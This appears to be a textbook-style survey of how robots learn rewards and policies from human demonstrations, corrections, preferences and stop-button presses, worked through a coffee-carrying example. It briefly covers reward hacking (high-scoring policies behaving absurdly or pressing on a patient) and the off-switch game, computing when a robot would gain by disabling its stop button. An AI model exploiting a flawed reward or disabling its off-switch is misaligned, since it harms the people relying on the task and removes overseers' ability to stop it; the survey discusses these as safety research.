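# Forms of Human Feedback for Teaching Robots and Other Learning Agents Tasks That Are Hard to Specify

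## Why robots are taught by feedback, and how feedback is read as a choice

In robot learning from human feedback, a person teaches a robot or a simulated agent by showing it what to do or by reacting to what it does. The person may perform the task, push the robot's arm off its course, take over the controls, say which of two attempts was better, or hit the stop button. Engineers have worked on the idea for several decades, beginning with programming by demonstration.

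Interest in teaching robots by feedback comes partly from the wish to use them among people. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues argue in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that neither programming in advance nor pretraining will be enough for such robots, because they will run into situations nobody prepared them for and will have to fit the preferences of their particular users. Interest also comes from the difficulty of specifying tasks. People can often tell a good attempt from a bad one at a glance without being able to write down a formula that separates the two.

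### The coffee example and the basic terms

A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk to the person who asked for it, and an open laptop is on the direct route. The person wants the coffee soon but does not want it to pass over the laptop. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a study of what robots can learn when people push them, used a task like this.

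The arm is the *learner* and the person is the *teacher*. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an attempt, such as the joint positions and motor actions from lifting the cup to setting it down. A *policy* is the rule the learner uses to pick an action from what it observes. A *reward function* scores behaviour, and the learner tries to maximise the score. It may do this by planning, if it can predict its own motion well, or by reinforcement learning, which means trying different behaviours and keeping those that score well.

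Reward functions usually score *features*, which are measurable properties of a trajectory. The coffee task needs two features, path length and laptop exposure, which is how much of the trip passes above the laptop. The common linear form is a weighted sum, r(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) lists its feature totals, and w lists the weights, which represent the teacher's priorities. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that engineers may pick the features by hand, learn them from data, or extract them from a language model given a description of the task.

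Suppose the arm can take three paths, and the teacher is either "careful" or "hasty". A careful teacher gives path length a weight of 1 and laptop exposure a weight of 2, while a hasty teacher gives them weights of 1 and 0.2. Both features are undesirable, so the reward is the negative of their weighted sum.

| Path | Length | Laptop exposure | Cost to the careful teacher | Cost to the hasty teacher |
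|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Small detour | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Wide detour | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The learner does not know whether it is working for the careful teacher, who wants the wide detour, or the hasty one, who wants the straight path. It can build a *reward model*, an estimate of the teacher's reward function fitted to feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe a learner that has no access to the true reward and optimises an estimate of it. They add that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem.

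### What goes wrong when engineers write the reward

With two features and three paths, an engineer could ask the owner and type in the weights. Real tasks have more features, and the desk changes. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) planned motions for an arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. Equal weights on all three features produced the right motion in two layouts, but so did many others among the 1,371 candidate weightings. In two new layouts, those other weightings sent the arm along very different paths, some too close to the person. An engineer who tests only in the first two layouts cannot tell whether her weights will work in the new ones.

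Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and weak evidence elsewhere.

The best-documented failures come from driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied the reward functions of ten in detail. For nine of the ten, it was possible to calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. Designers can easily make this mistake by accident. If a car is rewarded for progress, it has already collected half the trip's reward when it crashes at the halfway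 point, so the collision penalty has to be larger than that.

Knox and his co-authors then asked how often a car could crash before the reward function would rather leave it parked. If G is the total reward of a drive and p is the chance of arriving safely, the break-even point solves

G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes).

They converted p into kilometres per collision and compared it with accident figures for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a driver who crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would have been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road standards hardly apply. The drunk-driver figure is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

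All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. This procedure fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. It does not check what the reward would favour beyond the behaviour the designers saw.

Since then, language models have taken over much of the work of adjusting rewards. A model writes reward code, a learner trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But policies that score highly can still behave badly. Two members of the research team rated clips of the trained policies. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's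 own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To rule out the training as the cause, the team scripted two absurd behaviours, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and both earned comparable reward. In a task about scratching a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

There were only two raters, but rocking in place is easy to tell from walking. A more awkward problem for teaching by feedback is that people can judge robot behaviour well only so far as they can see what matters. In the same ratings, the raters' view of whether the task was complete agreed well with the benchmark on tabletop manipulation (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on assistive care (0.36), where success can depend on contact forces that do not show on video.

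A flawed reward can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on the engineer's reward. A person compares that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, and the method changes the reward only where it had scored behaviour too highly. On benchmarks that expose this kind of failure, the repaired rewards did substantially better than rewards learned from preferences alone.

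### Learning a reward or learning the actions

A learner can also do without a reward and train its policy to match the teacher's action in each situation. This is how engineers usually specialise vision-language-action policies, which are large pretrained robot policies that map camera images and an instruction to motions. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that this usually takes hundreds of good demonstrations per task, most of them given by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely.

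Copying is simple, and it avoids the failures described in the last few paragraphs because the learner has no score to exploit. Its weakness is that it shows the learner what to do but not why. An arm that has only copied a curve to the left on one desk has no basis for curving right when somebody moves the laptop, whereas an arm that has learned to avoid exposure to the laptop can plan a new path.

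Losey and colleagues simulated the difference with the coffee task. A simulated teacher pushed the robot back towards the desired path whenever it strayed too far. One version of the robot bent its planned path in the direction of each push and kept the bend. The other treated each push as evidence about the weight on the laptop feature and replanned the whole path. The second version avoided the laptop unaided after four corrections. The first needed more pushes and more total effort from the teacher, because each push changed its path only locally. The set-up favoured reward learning. The robot was a point moving in a plane, and it lacked only the weight for the laptop. It already had "laptop" on its list of features, and without that feature it would have had no weight to adjust.

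A reward model carries over to new layouts better than copied actions do, provided its features are right, but it brings back the danger that the learner will find a bad way to score well. Most of what follows concerns reward models, because it is harder to decide what a piece of feedback means when learning one.

### Feedback as a choice

Choosing the better of two videos, pushing a robot's elbow and pressing its stop button produce very different kinds of data. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed one way to interpret them all. The teacher could always have done something else, so the learner can treat her action as a choice and infer which reward function would make that choice sensible.

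To read feedback as a choice, the learner needs a *choice set* C, the options it assumes the teacher chose from. The set may be explicit, as when a screen shows exactly two videos. More often it is implicit, because a person who demonstrates a task picks one motion out of all those she could have performed, and nobody lists the rest. Jeon and colleagues point out that an implicit set is useful because the teacher searches through a huge number of options, but risky because the learner has to guess what they were.

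It also needs a *grounding function* ψ, which maps each option to the trajectory or set of trajectories it stands for. This mapping is needed because rewards score trajectories, and some options, such as pressing a button, are not trajectories. For videos and demonstrations the grounding is trivial, because each option is already a trajectory.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the teacher could have performed | The trajectory itself |
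| Correction by hand | Every push the teacher could have given at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the point to which the push moved the arm |
| Preference | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Improved trajectory | The learner's trajectory and the teacher's improved version | The trajectory itself |
| Switching off | Pressing the button, or doing nothing | Pressing: the motion so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the rest of the planned trajectory |

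The model then says how likely each option is:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c))).

Dividing this expression by its sum over every option in C gives a probability. When an option stands for several trajectories, their average reward replaces r. Options with higher reward are more likely to be chosen, but the best one is not certain to be.

The *rationality coefficient*, β, determines how much more likely the teacher is to choose a better option. At β = 0, the teacher picks at random and the feedback carries no information about the reward. As β grows, the teacher picks the best option more reliably. A negative β would describe someone who tends to choose badly on purpose. With β = 2, an option that is better by one unit of reward is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as its rival. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β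 leaves the predictions unchanged.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. Suppose the teacher's choices fall short of the best reward by some amount ε on average, and the modeller assumes nothing else about her. The distribution that adds the least extra information, the one of maximum entropy, is then exactly this formula. Each value of ε corresponds to one value of β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This makes the formula a reasonable default, but the derivation is not evidence that people err in this way, and much research on human judgement has found errors that lean consistently in one direction.

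The last step is Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that a teacher with that reward would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

The next piece of feedback, of whatever kind, starts from the updated probabilities.

The same framework covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice between trajectories, such as the instruction "Do not go into the water." A robot that never moves would satisfy this instruction, but a learner that considers what else the speaker could have said can infer that she didn't mean that, because if she had wanted the robot to stay put, she would have said so. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) later used the framework to define six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings, and Larian,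 Lin and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*.

### The coffee example worked through

Let β be 2, and let the learner start with a probability of 0.5 that the teacher is careful.

Suppose the teacher sees the straight path and the wide detour and prefers the detour. For a careful teacher, the detour has a cost of 1.6 and the straight path a cost of 3.0, so the formula gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.8), or 0.94. For a hasty teacher, the costs are 1.6 and 1.2, and the probability is 0.31. Since the prior is even, the learner's probability that the teacher is careful becomes 0.94/(0.94 + 0.31) = 0.75.

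The size of this change in belief depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5 the same answer would have raised the belief only to 0.60, and at β = 10 to 0.98. If a modeller overestimates the teacher's reliability, the learner becomes confident too quickly.

Now suppose the teacher demonstrates the wide detour when all three paths are available. A careful teacher does this with probability 0.73 and a hasty one with probability 0.20, so the belief that she is careful rises to 0.79. This is slightly higher than after the preference for the same path, because she has now also passed over the small detour.

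If the teacher never makes mistakes, each piece of feedback constrains w, the unknown weight on laptop exposure, with the weight on length fixed at 1. Preferring the wide detour to the straight path means that 1.6 is less than 1.0 + w, so w must be above 0.6. Demonstrating the wide detour means that it also beats the small one, which raises the lower bound to 0.8. Each rejected option adds an inequality, so feedback that rejects many options can narrow the range of w considerably.

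Larian and colleagues measured this effect in a small simulated environment by computing how much of the space of possible weights remained after five pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the least and emergency stops the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least, because they can involve any two trajectories, while a demonstration shows only which trajectory is best. These results describe what feedback from an ideal teacher could convey, not what people convey in practice.

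### When the learner has the wrong choice set

Suppose next that the arm starts on the straight path, its factory default, and the teacher nudges it onto the small detour. We can read the nudge as a choice of the detour over the straight path. A careful teacher would make that choice with probability 0.83 and a hasty one with probability 0.45, so the robot's belief that the teacher is careful rises to 0.65. This seems right, because someone who moves the cup away from a laptop probably cares about the laptop.

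If the software instead treats the resulting path as a demonstration, it assumes the teacher chose from all three paths. A careful teacher who could have chosen the wide detour would pick the small one with probability 0.22, while a hasty teacher would pick it with probability 0.36. The learner's belief that the teacher is careful falls to 0.38, so the same push and the same formula now lead to the opposite conclusion.

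If the learner treats the nudge as a choice between two paths, it infers that w is above 0.4. Adding the wide detour as a third option leads it to infer also that the teacher prefers the small detour to the wide one, which requires w to be below 0.8. The teacher never expressed that second preference, and the learner inferred it only because she moved the arm no farther.

Whether she turned down the wide detour depends on what she could do and what she expected of the arm. In the table above, the choice set for a correction is every possible push. If she could have pushed the arm all the way onto the wide detour with no extra trouble, the three-way reading is correct and 0.38 is the right answer. The reading is wrong if she lacked the reach or strength, or if she expected the arm to infer the rest from a smaller push. Losey and colleagues address part of this problem by including a penalty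 for effort in their model of the teacher, so a small push doesn't have to mean that the teacher wanted only a small change.

One misread nudge may do no visible harm. After it, a planner that uses the average of the two candidate weights would set w to 0.88 and still choose the wide detour. If the same thing happened on the next trip, the average would drop to 0.69, and the careful teacher's pushes away from the laptop would have led the arm to choose the small detour, which takes the cup over the laptop's edge.

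Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such errors in general in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she did not notice the cheaper and fuller one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They also ran simulations on small grids with patches of lava, in which a simulated teacher demonstrated the best path from one set of options while the learner assumed a different set. They measured how much reward this learner lost compared with one that had the right set.

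The typical loss was zero, because the error usually did not change which path the learner chose, but some losses were large. Losses were worst when the teacher had options the learner did not know about and lacked the best option the learner assumed she had. The average loss was then 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. In one such case, the teacher had only poor paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the learner's assumed set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the learner inferred that she preferred long paths through lava.

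Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, which makes the worst combination less likely. This can still mislead the learner. In the coffee example, the assumed set contained everything the teacher could do plus a better path that she could not offer, and the belief moved the wrong way. In the grid simulations, this kind of error led to an average loss of 0.23, which is far less than 2.06 but not negligible. Where the interface can record that a signal was a push and how far the push could have gone, it seems better to record this than to assume a large set.

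### Switching the robot off

Pressing a stop button can be read as choosing to have the learner stand still from then on rather than do whatever it was about to do. The press carries only one bit and doesn't show what the teacher wanted instead, so it can seem like the least informative form of feedback.

To handle this, the coffee example needs one more feature, a reward of 2 to both teachers for delivering the coffee. Without it, path length and laptop exposure are the only penalties, so an arm that never moves has none, and every teacher should switch it off at once. The earlier results do not change, because all three paths deliver the coffee. Now suppose the arm heads down the straight path, and the teacher stops it after a length of 0.4, just short of the laptop. Stopping leaves either teacher with a reward of −0.4. Going on would have given the careful teacher −1.0 and the hasty one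 0.8. A careful teacher presses the button with probability 0.77 and a hasty one with probability 0.08, so a press raises belief in "careful" from 0.5 to 0.90. The press is strong evidence here because the teacher gives up her coffee by pressing.

The learner can also interpret doing nothing as a choice. If the teacher lets the arm pass over the laptop, the learner's belief in "careful" drops to 0.20. This inference holds only if she was watching. If she was in the next room, she did not choose to stay silent, so the learner should not change its belief.

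This reading of the button matters for safety. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyzed a robot that can disable its own switch. Such a robot has a reason to leave the switch working if it is unsure of its objective and treats a press as evidence about it, provided the person is not too irrational. If it is sure of its objective, it can only lose by being stopped. In the coffee example, going on is worth −0.6 compared with stopping if the teacher is careful, and 1.2 if she is hasty. An arm that considers the two equally likely can therefore expect 0.3 if it disables the button. If it leaves the decision to a teacher with β = 2, it can expect 0.48, because she will usually stop the trips that should be stopped. If she presses at random, it can expect only 0.15, so it does better by disabling the button.

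The arm's uncertainty about its teacher matters as much as the teacher's reliability. An arm that was certain its teacher was hasty would expect 1.2 from disabling the button and 1.10 from leaving it alone, because it would foresee only mistaken presses. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot never disables its switch when the person is fully rational, but that when the person makes errors, it leaves the switch alone only if it is still uncertain about what she wants.

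## Demonstrations of the task

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the whole task, so the learner gets a complete example, whereas a stop button only lets her reject a motion. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from them.

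### How people give demonstrations

When a teacher guides a robot arm by hand, its joint sensors record the positions it passes through, so every recorded pose is one the robot can reach. But the cameras also record her hands and body, which will not be there when the robot works alone, and a policy trained on those images may come to depend on them. Engineers can avoid this by filming the arm as it replays the motion without her. Force readings are harder to correct, because they combine the force of her pushing with the force of contact between the gripper and the object. Guiding by hand is also awkward for robots with two arms and for robot hands with many joints.

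In remote control, or teleoperation, the teacher uses a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. The robot's cameras record the same kind of view they will have in use, and the log contains the command behind each motion, so the data suit cloning well. The teacher loses most of her sense of touch unless the device feeds forces back to her, and she tends to move slowly. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, says that people's demonstrations are often poor, partly because teleoperation is difficult, robots have many degrees of freedom and human cognition is limited.

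People move most naturally when they do the task with their own hands, in front of a camera or wearing motion-capture markers. These recordings are easy to collect, but they contain no robot actions, and video doesn't show how hard the person pressed. A robot's arm also bends differently from a person's, so someone has to translate the motion into movements the robot can make. A grip that depends on a soft thumb may have no good translation. Roboticists call this mismatch between the movements a teacher can show and those the robot can carry out the correspondence problem.

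No interface records the paths the teacher would have demonstrated if they had been easier. If she demonstrates the small detour only because the wide one is too hard to steer with a joystick, the learner may wrongly infer that she prefers the small one, as it misinterpreted the nudge.

### Cloning, and how errors build up

Cloning is ordinary supervised learning. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, write its simplest loss as

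L = E ‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖²,

where o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, a is the teacher's action and π is the policy. Squared error has an obvious weakness. If half the demonstrations pass the laptop on the left and half on the right, the action that minimises the loss goes straight over it. Many current policies therefore use diffusion models or related methods, which turn random noise into an action step by step and can represent both routes.

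A harder problem is that the learner's actions determine what it sees next. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) described how this can make errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the teacher encountered. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the teacher never went, and without examples to follow, it may err at every later step. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, about one run in ten contains a mistake, and the first occurs halfway through on average. In the worst case, this gives about 5 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors did not compound.

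Whether errors build up this fast depends on the kind of action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the growth can be linear instead of quadratic. Their result assumes a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner that can represent her policy with one set of parameters for all time steps, and a loss that penalises giving her action a low probability. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policies did not do worse relative to the expert as tasks got longer.

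The proof relies on the learner matching the teacher's action exactly most of the time. This is feasible when the learner chooses among a few game moves, but not when it outputs continuous motor commands. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some such tasks the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the robot settles down on its own after a disturbance. The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies learned from demonstrations alone, and also to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot practise.

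Their proof uses two robots that respond differently to commands. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which robot it controls, and reactions that steady one robot destabilise the other. Any simple policy that imitates the teacher closely will therefore fail on one of them. In a simulation of a similar system, random commands, or none at all, eventually produced smaller errors than every learned policy the team tried.

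Real robots do better than this, partly because of action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them out without using new observations. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain that a slightly wrong policy can amplify an error each time it reacts to it, whereas the error dies out if a stable robot is left alone. They prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the robot is stable without feedback from the policy. Arms that take target positions as commands usually meet this condition, because a low-level controller keeps pulling them towards the target.

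For less stable robots, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances during some demonstrations. The disturbances add examples of recovery, which flawless demonstrations lack. On one simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that require repeated advice from the expert. However, the theory assumes that the expert always responds the same way in the same state, which may not be true of a person whose controls keep jolting.

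### Inferring a reward by maximum entropy

The best-known version of inverse reinforcement learning comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrations and which otherwise favours no trajectory over another. When the robot's motion is predictable, the answer has the same form as the choice model for feedback:

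P(ξ | w) = exp(w · Φ(ξ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w · Φ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the teacher could have produced. There is no separate β, because the weights absorb it.

The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If Φ̄ is the average of the demonstrated features, the average log-likelihood is

L(w) = w · Φ̄ − log Z(w).

Differentiating log Z(w) gives the sum of Φ(ξ) · P(ξ | w) over all trajectories, which is the average feature total the model expects. The gradient is therefore

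∇L(w) = Φ̄ − E[Φ(ξ) | w],

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the model expects more laptop exposure than the teacher showed, the learner makes exposure more costly, and it stops when the two agree.

Suppose the coffee teacher demonstrates ten trips: seven wide detours, two small ones and one straight path. Their average laptop exposure is 0.2. β is fixed at 2 and the weight on length at 1, while the penalty on exposure starts at 0. At first, the model gives short paths higher probability and its average exposure is 0.68, so the gradient raises the penalty. At a penalty of 2, the model's average is 0.16, which is slightly too low. It matches the demonstrated average at a penalty of about 1.74.

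With that penalty, the wide detour is clearly the best path, so a planner will choose it every time and do better than the teacher, who strayed over the laptop on three trips out of ten. A policy that copied her mix of paths would repeat those mistakes.

Adding up every trajectory is impossible for most tasks, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the task. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this with two passes. The first works backwards from the end and computes, for each state, the total exponentiated reward of all possible continuations. The ratios of these totals give the probability of each action. The second pass works forwards from the start and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the expected features.

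They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who had covered more than 100,000 miles. The method needs only behaviour, so it could learn from drivers who were just doing their jobs. It learned weights for 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and destination. On average, 79% of the distance matched the driver's actual route, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route and about 78% for the best competing form of inverse reinforcement learning. To speed up computation, the team counted only reasonably good routes as alternatives, which assumes that drivers choose only among such routes.

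The original method is less reliable when actions have random outcomes, because it then uses an approximation. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) showed that the resulting gradients are inexact and lead to worse rewards. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a follow-up method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, deals with this problem. Recent papers such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still use the basic likelihood and gradient.

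### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

If the coffee teacher never errs and always demonstrates the wide detour, any exposure penalty above 0.8 fits her behaviour equally well. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes all paths equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and suggested preferring rewards that put the demonstrated policy as far ahead of worse ones as possible.

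Maximum entropy rules out the all-zero reward, because under that reward the teacher would pick paths at random. But the wide detour has an exposure of 0, and the model's expected exposure is above 0 at any finite penalty, so the gradient raises the penalty without limit. Learners need a prior or regularization that discourages large weights to stop this, and the algorithm in the taxi study had a similar effect built in.

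Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Adding the same amount to the reward of all three paths leaves every probability unchanged, so completed trips cannot reveal the reward of 2 for delivering the coffee. If clutter blocks every path except the one over the laptop, a learner that has seen only completed trips has no basis for deciding whether to take it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch identified exactly which rewards lead to the same policy in models of this kind, and showed that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments help distinguish them. A teacher who sometimes leaves the coffee where it is because the desk is too full would provide useful evidence about the reward for delivery.

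### Whether people demonstrate what they want

All of this assumes that the teacher's behaviour reflects her wishes, apart from some random error. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that students would not recognise their own driving by its quirks.

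Participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.0121). On each task, 80 to 93% chose the style they believed was theirs, but 46 to 67% misidentified their own. Their perceived defensiveness correlated only weakly with how defensively they had driven (r = 0.40). A car that learned from their driving would therefore have driven in a style many of them did not want.

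The size of the effect is uncertain. The statistical test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as separate observations, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The difference was significant on two of the four tasks, and on one of the other two people chose a style more aggressive than their own. The simulator did not move, so passengers could not feel hard braking. Still, the finding that people do not recognise their own driving is a problem for any method that relies on them to show what they want.

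In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) studied how people choose under risk. They asked 30 people online whether they would stop or accelerate at a yellow light. Running a red light would result in a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them return a rental car late and pay a fine. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. In a second study, 50 people chose between a stable tower of cups worth 20 points and an unstable one that was worth 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. Most chose the stable tower, although the unstable one was worth 21 points on average. Ten other people built towers with a real robot arm and chose the stable design in 75% of trials.

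The standard choice model cannot produce this pattern, because for any β of zero or more it predicts that people choose the option with the higher expected reward at least half the time. A learner that uses the model must therefore change its estimate of the reward, and might infer that people dislike unstable towers for their own sake. Kwon and colleagues instead used prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. With typical parameters, people in this model treat a 5% risk as if it were about 13%. Prospect theory predicted the participants' choices much better in the risky cases where they did not choose the option with the higher expected reward.

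In *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, Bıyık cites this study as evidence that human demonstrations are unreliable even in driving. The evidence is indirect, since participants in the driving part answered survey questions and did not drive. Their mistakes were also minor. A player who picks the stable tower gives up one point on average, and when one option at the traffic light was far better than the other, participants chose it 93% of the time. Basu's participants did drive, but their results raise a different difficulty, because they may have driven just as they meant to and still wanted a different style of driving as passengers.

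### Learning from ranked poor demonstrations

A teacher who cannot perform a task well may still be able to rank her attempts. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher scores, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on that reward. On several Atari games and simulated movement tasks, the policy often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

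In the coffee example, suppose the teacher manages only the straight path and the small detour, and ranks the detour higher. A learner that infers a high penalty on laptop exposure will go further than she did and choose the wide detour. But her ranking implies only that the penalty is above 0.4, and the wide detour is better than the small one only if the penalty is above 0.8. If the penalty is between those values, a learner that assumes less exposure is always better will choose a worse path than the teacher's best. The learner improves on the teacher only if the trend in her attempts continues beyond the best of them.

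Later work tried to do without the human ranking. Brown and his colleagues cloned a policy, added increasing amounts of noise to its actions, and assumed that noisier attempts were worse. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) found that this approach was brittle because it relied on wrong assumptions about how performance falls as noise rises. They estimated that relationship from data, and the correlation between learned and true reward rose from about 0.75 to about 0.95. They also taught a robot a table-tennis stroke that was faster and had more topspin than the user's own.

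### Demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

Demonstrations are now the main training material for general-purpose robot policies. The company Physical Intelligence pretrained one such policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). Ten thousand hours is about five years of full-time work for one person. In their review of 183 publications, Sa and colleagues conclude that variety in the data, especially across different robots, improves generalisation more reliably than quantity.

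An imitating policy can beat the average teacher if different teachers make mistakes at different moments and the policy takes the most common action at each point. Amin and colleagues write that such a policy can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, which is too strong as a strict rule. But the policy has no examples of a speed or technique that nobody showed, which matters when the demonstrations come from people steering cautiously by remote control.

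The best evidence that imitation leaves room for improvement comes from robots that also practise. RECAP, a method from Amin and colleagues, trains a policy on demonstrations, its own attempts and human takeovers. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. But practice also gave the policy new data from those tasks, so further demonstrations might also have helped. Sa and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from practice as the emerging way to get past the limits of demonstrations.

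Some reward-learning methods also use demonstrations only as a starting point. In DemPref, which Bıyık describes, the robot first estimates the reward from demonstrations, then refines that estimate using the teacher's preferences between trajectories.

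## Corrections to the robot's motion, by hand and in words

To correct a robot, the teacher only has to change the part of its motion she dislikes. Engineers long treated a person's push on a robot arm as a disturbance, so the arm gave way for safety and returned to its plan as soon as the person let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that a push is information about how the robot should do its task. Losey and colleagues later expanded this work with a method fast enough to change the robot's behaviour during the same attempt.

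### From a push to a new reward

Suppose the arm is carrying the coffee along the straight path, and the teacher pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. It yields to her hand but resists a little, so she can feel where the plan would take it.

Her push moves the arm at one moment only. She presumably does not want a path with a single spike in it, so the robot spreads the displacement along the path:

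ξ_h = ξ_r + μ A⁻¹ U.

Here ξ_r is the planned path and ξ_h is the path the robot assumes she intended. U contains her force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, while the two ends stay fixed. With the team's version of A, if a path has three points between its ends and she moves the middle one by 10 cm, the points on either side move by 5 cm.

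The robot then compares the features of the two paths and changes its reward weights θ by a multiple of the difference:

θ_new = θ + α (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)).

If the bent path has more of some feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature rises. For cost weights, as in the coffee example, the sign flips, so the weight rises on a feature that the teacher reduced. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and carries on. It plans from the original starting point, not from where she has pushed the arm, because otherwise the arm would stop resisting her and she could no longer feel its plan.

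To derive the update rule, Losey and colleagues start from the choice model with their penalty for effort. An exact calculation would sum over every path the person could have intended, so they approximate the sum using the robot's current path. They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the initial ones, with a variance of α, so the step size should be larger when the initial weights are less certain. The rule closely resembles the maximum-entropy gradient for demonstrations, except that it uses the features of the robot's own path in place of the expected features under the model. It also matches a rule from coactive learning, in which the teacher repeatedly returns a slightly improved version of the robot's trajectory.

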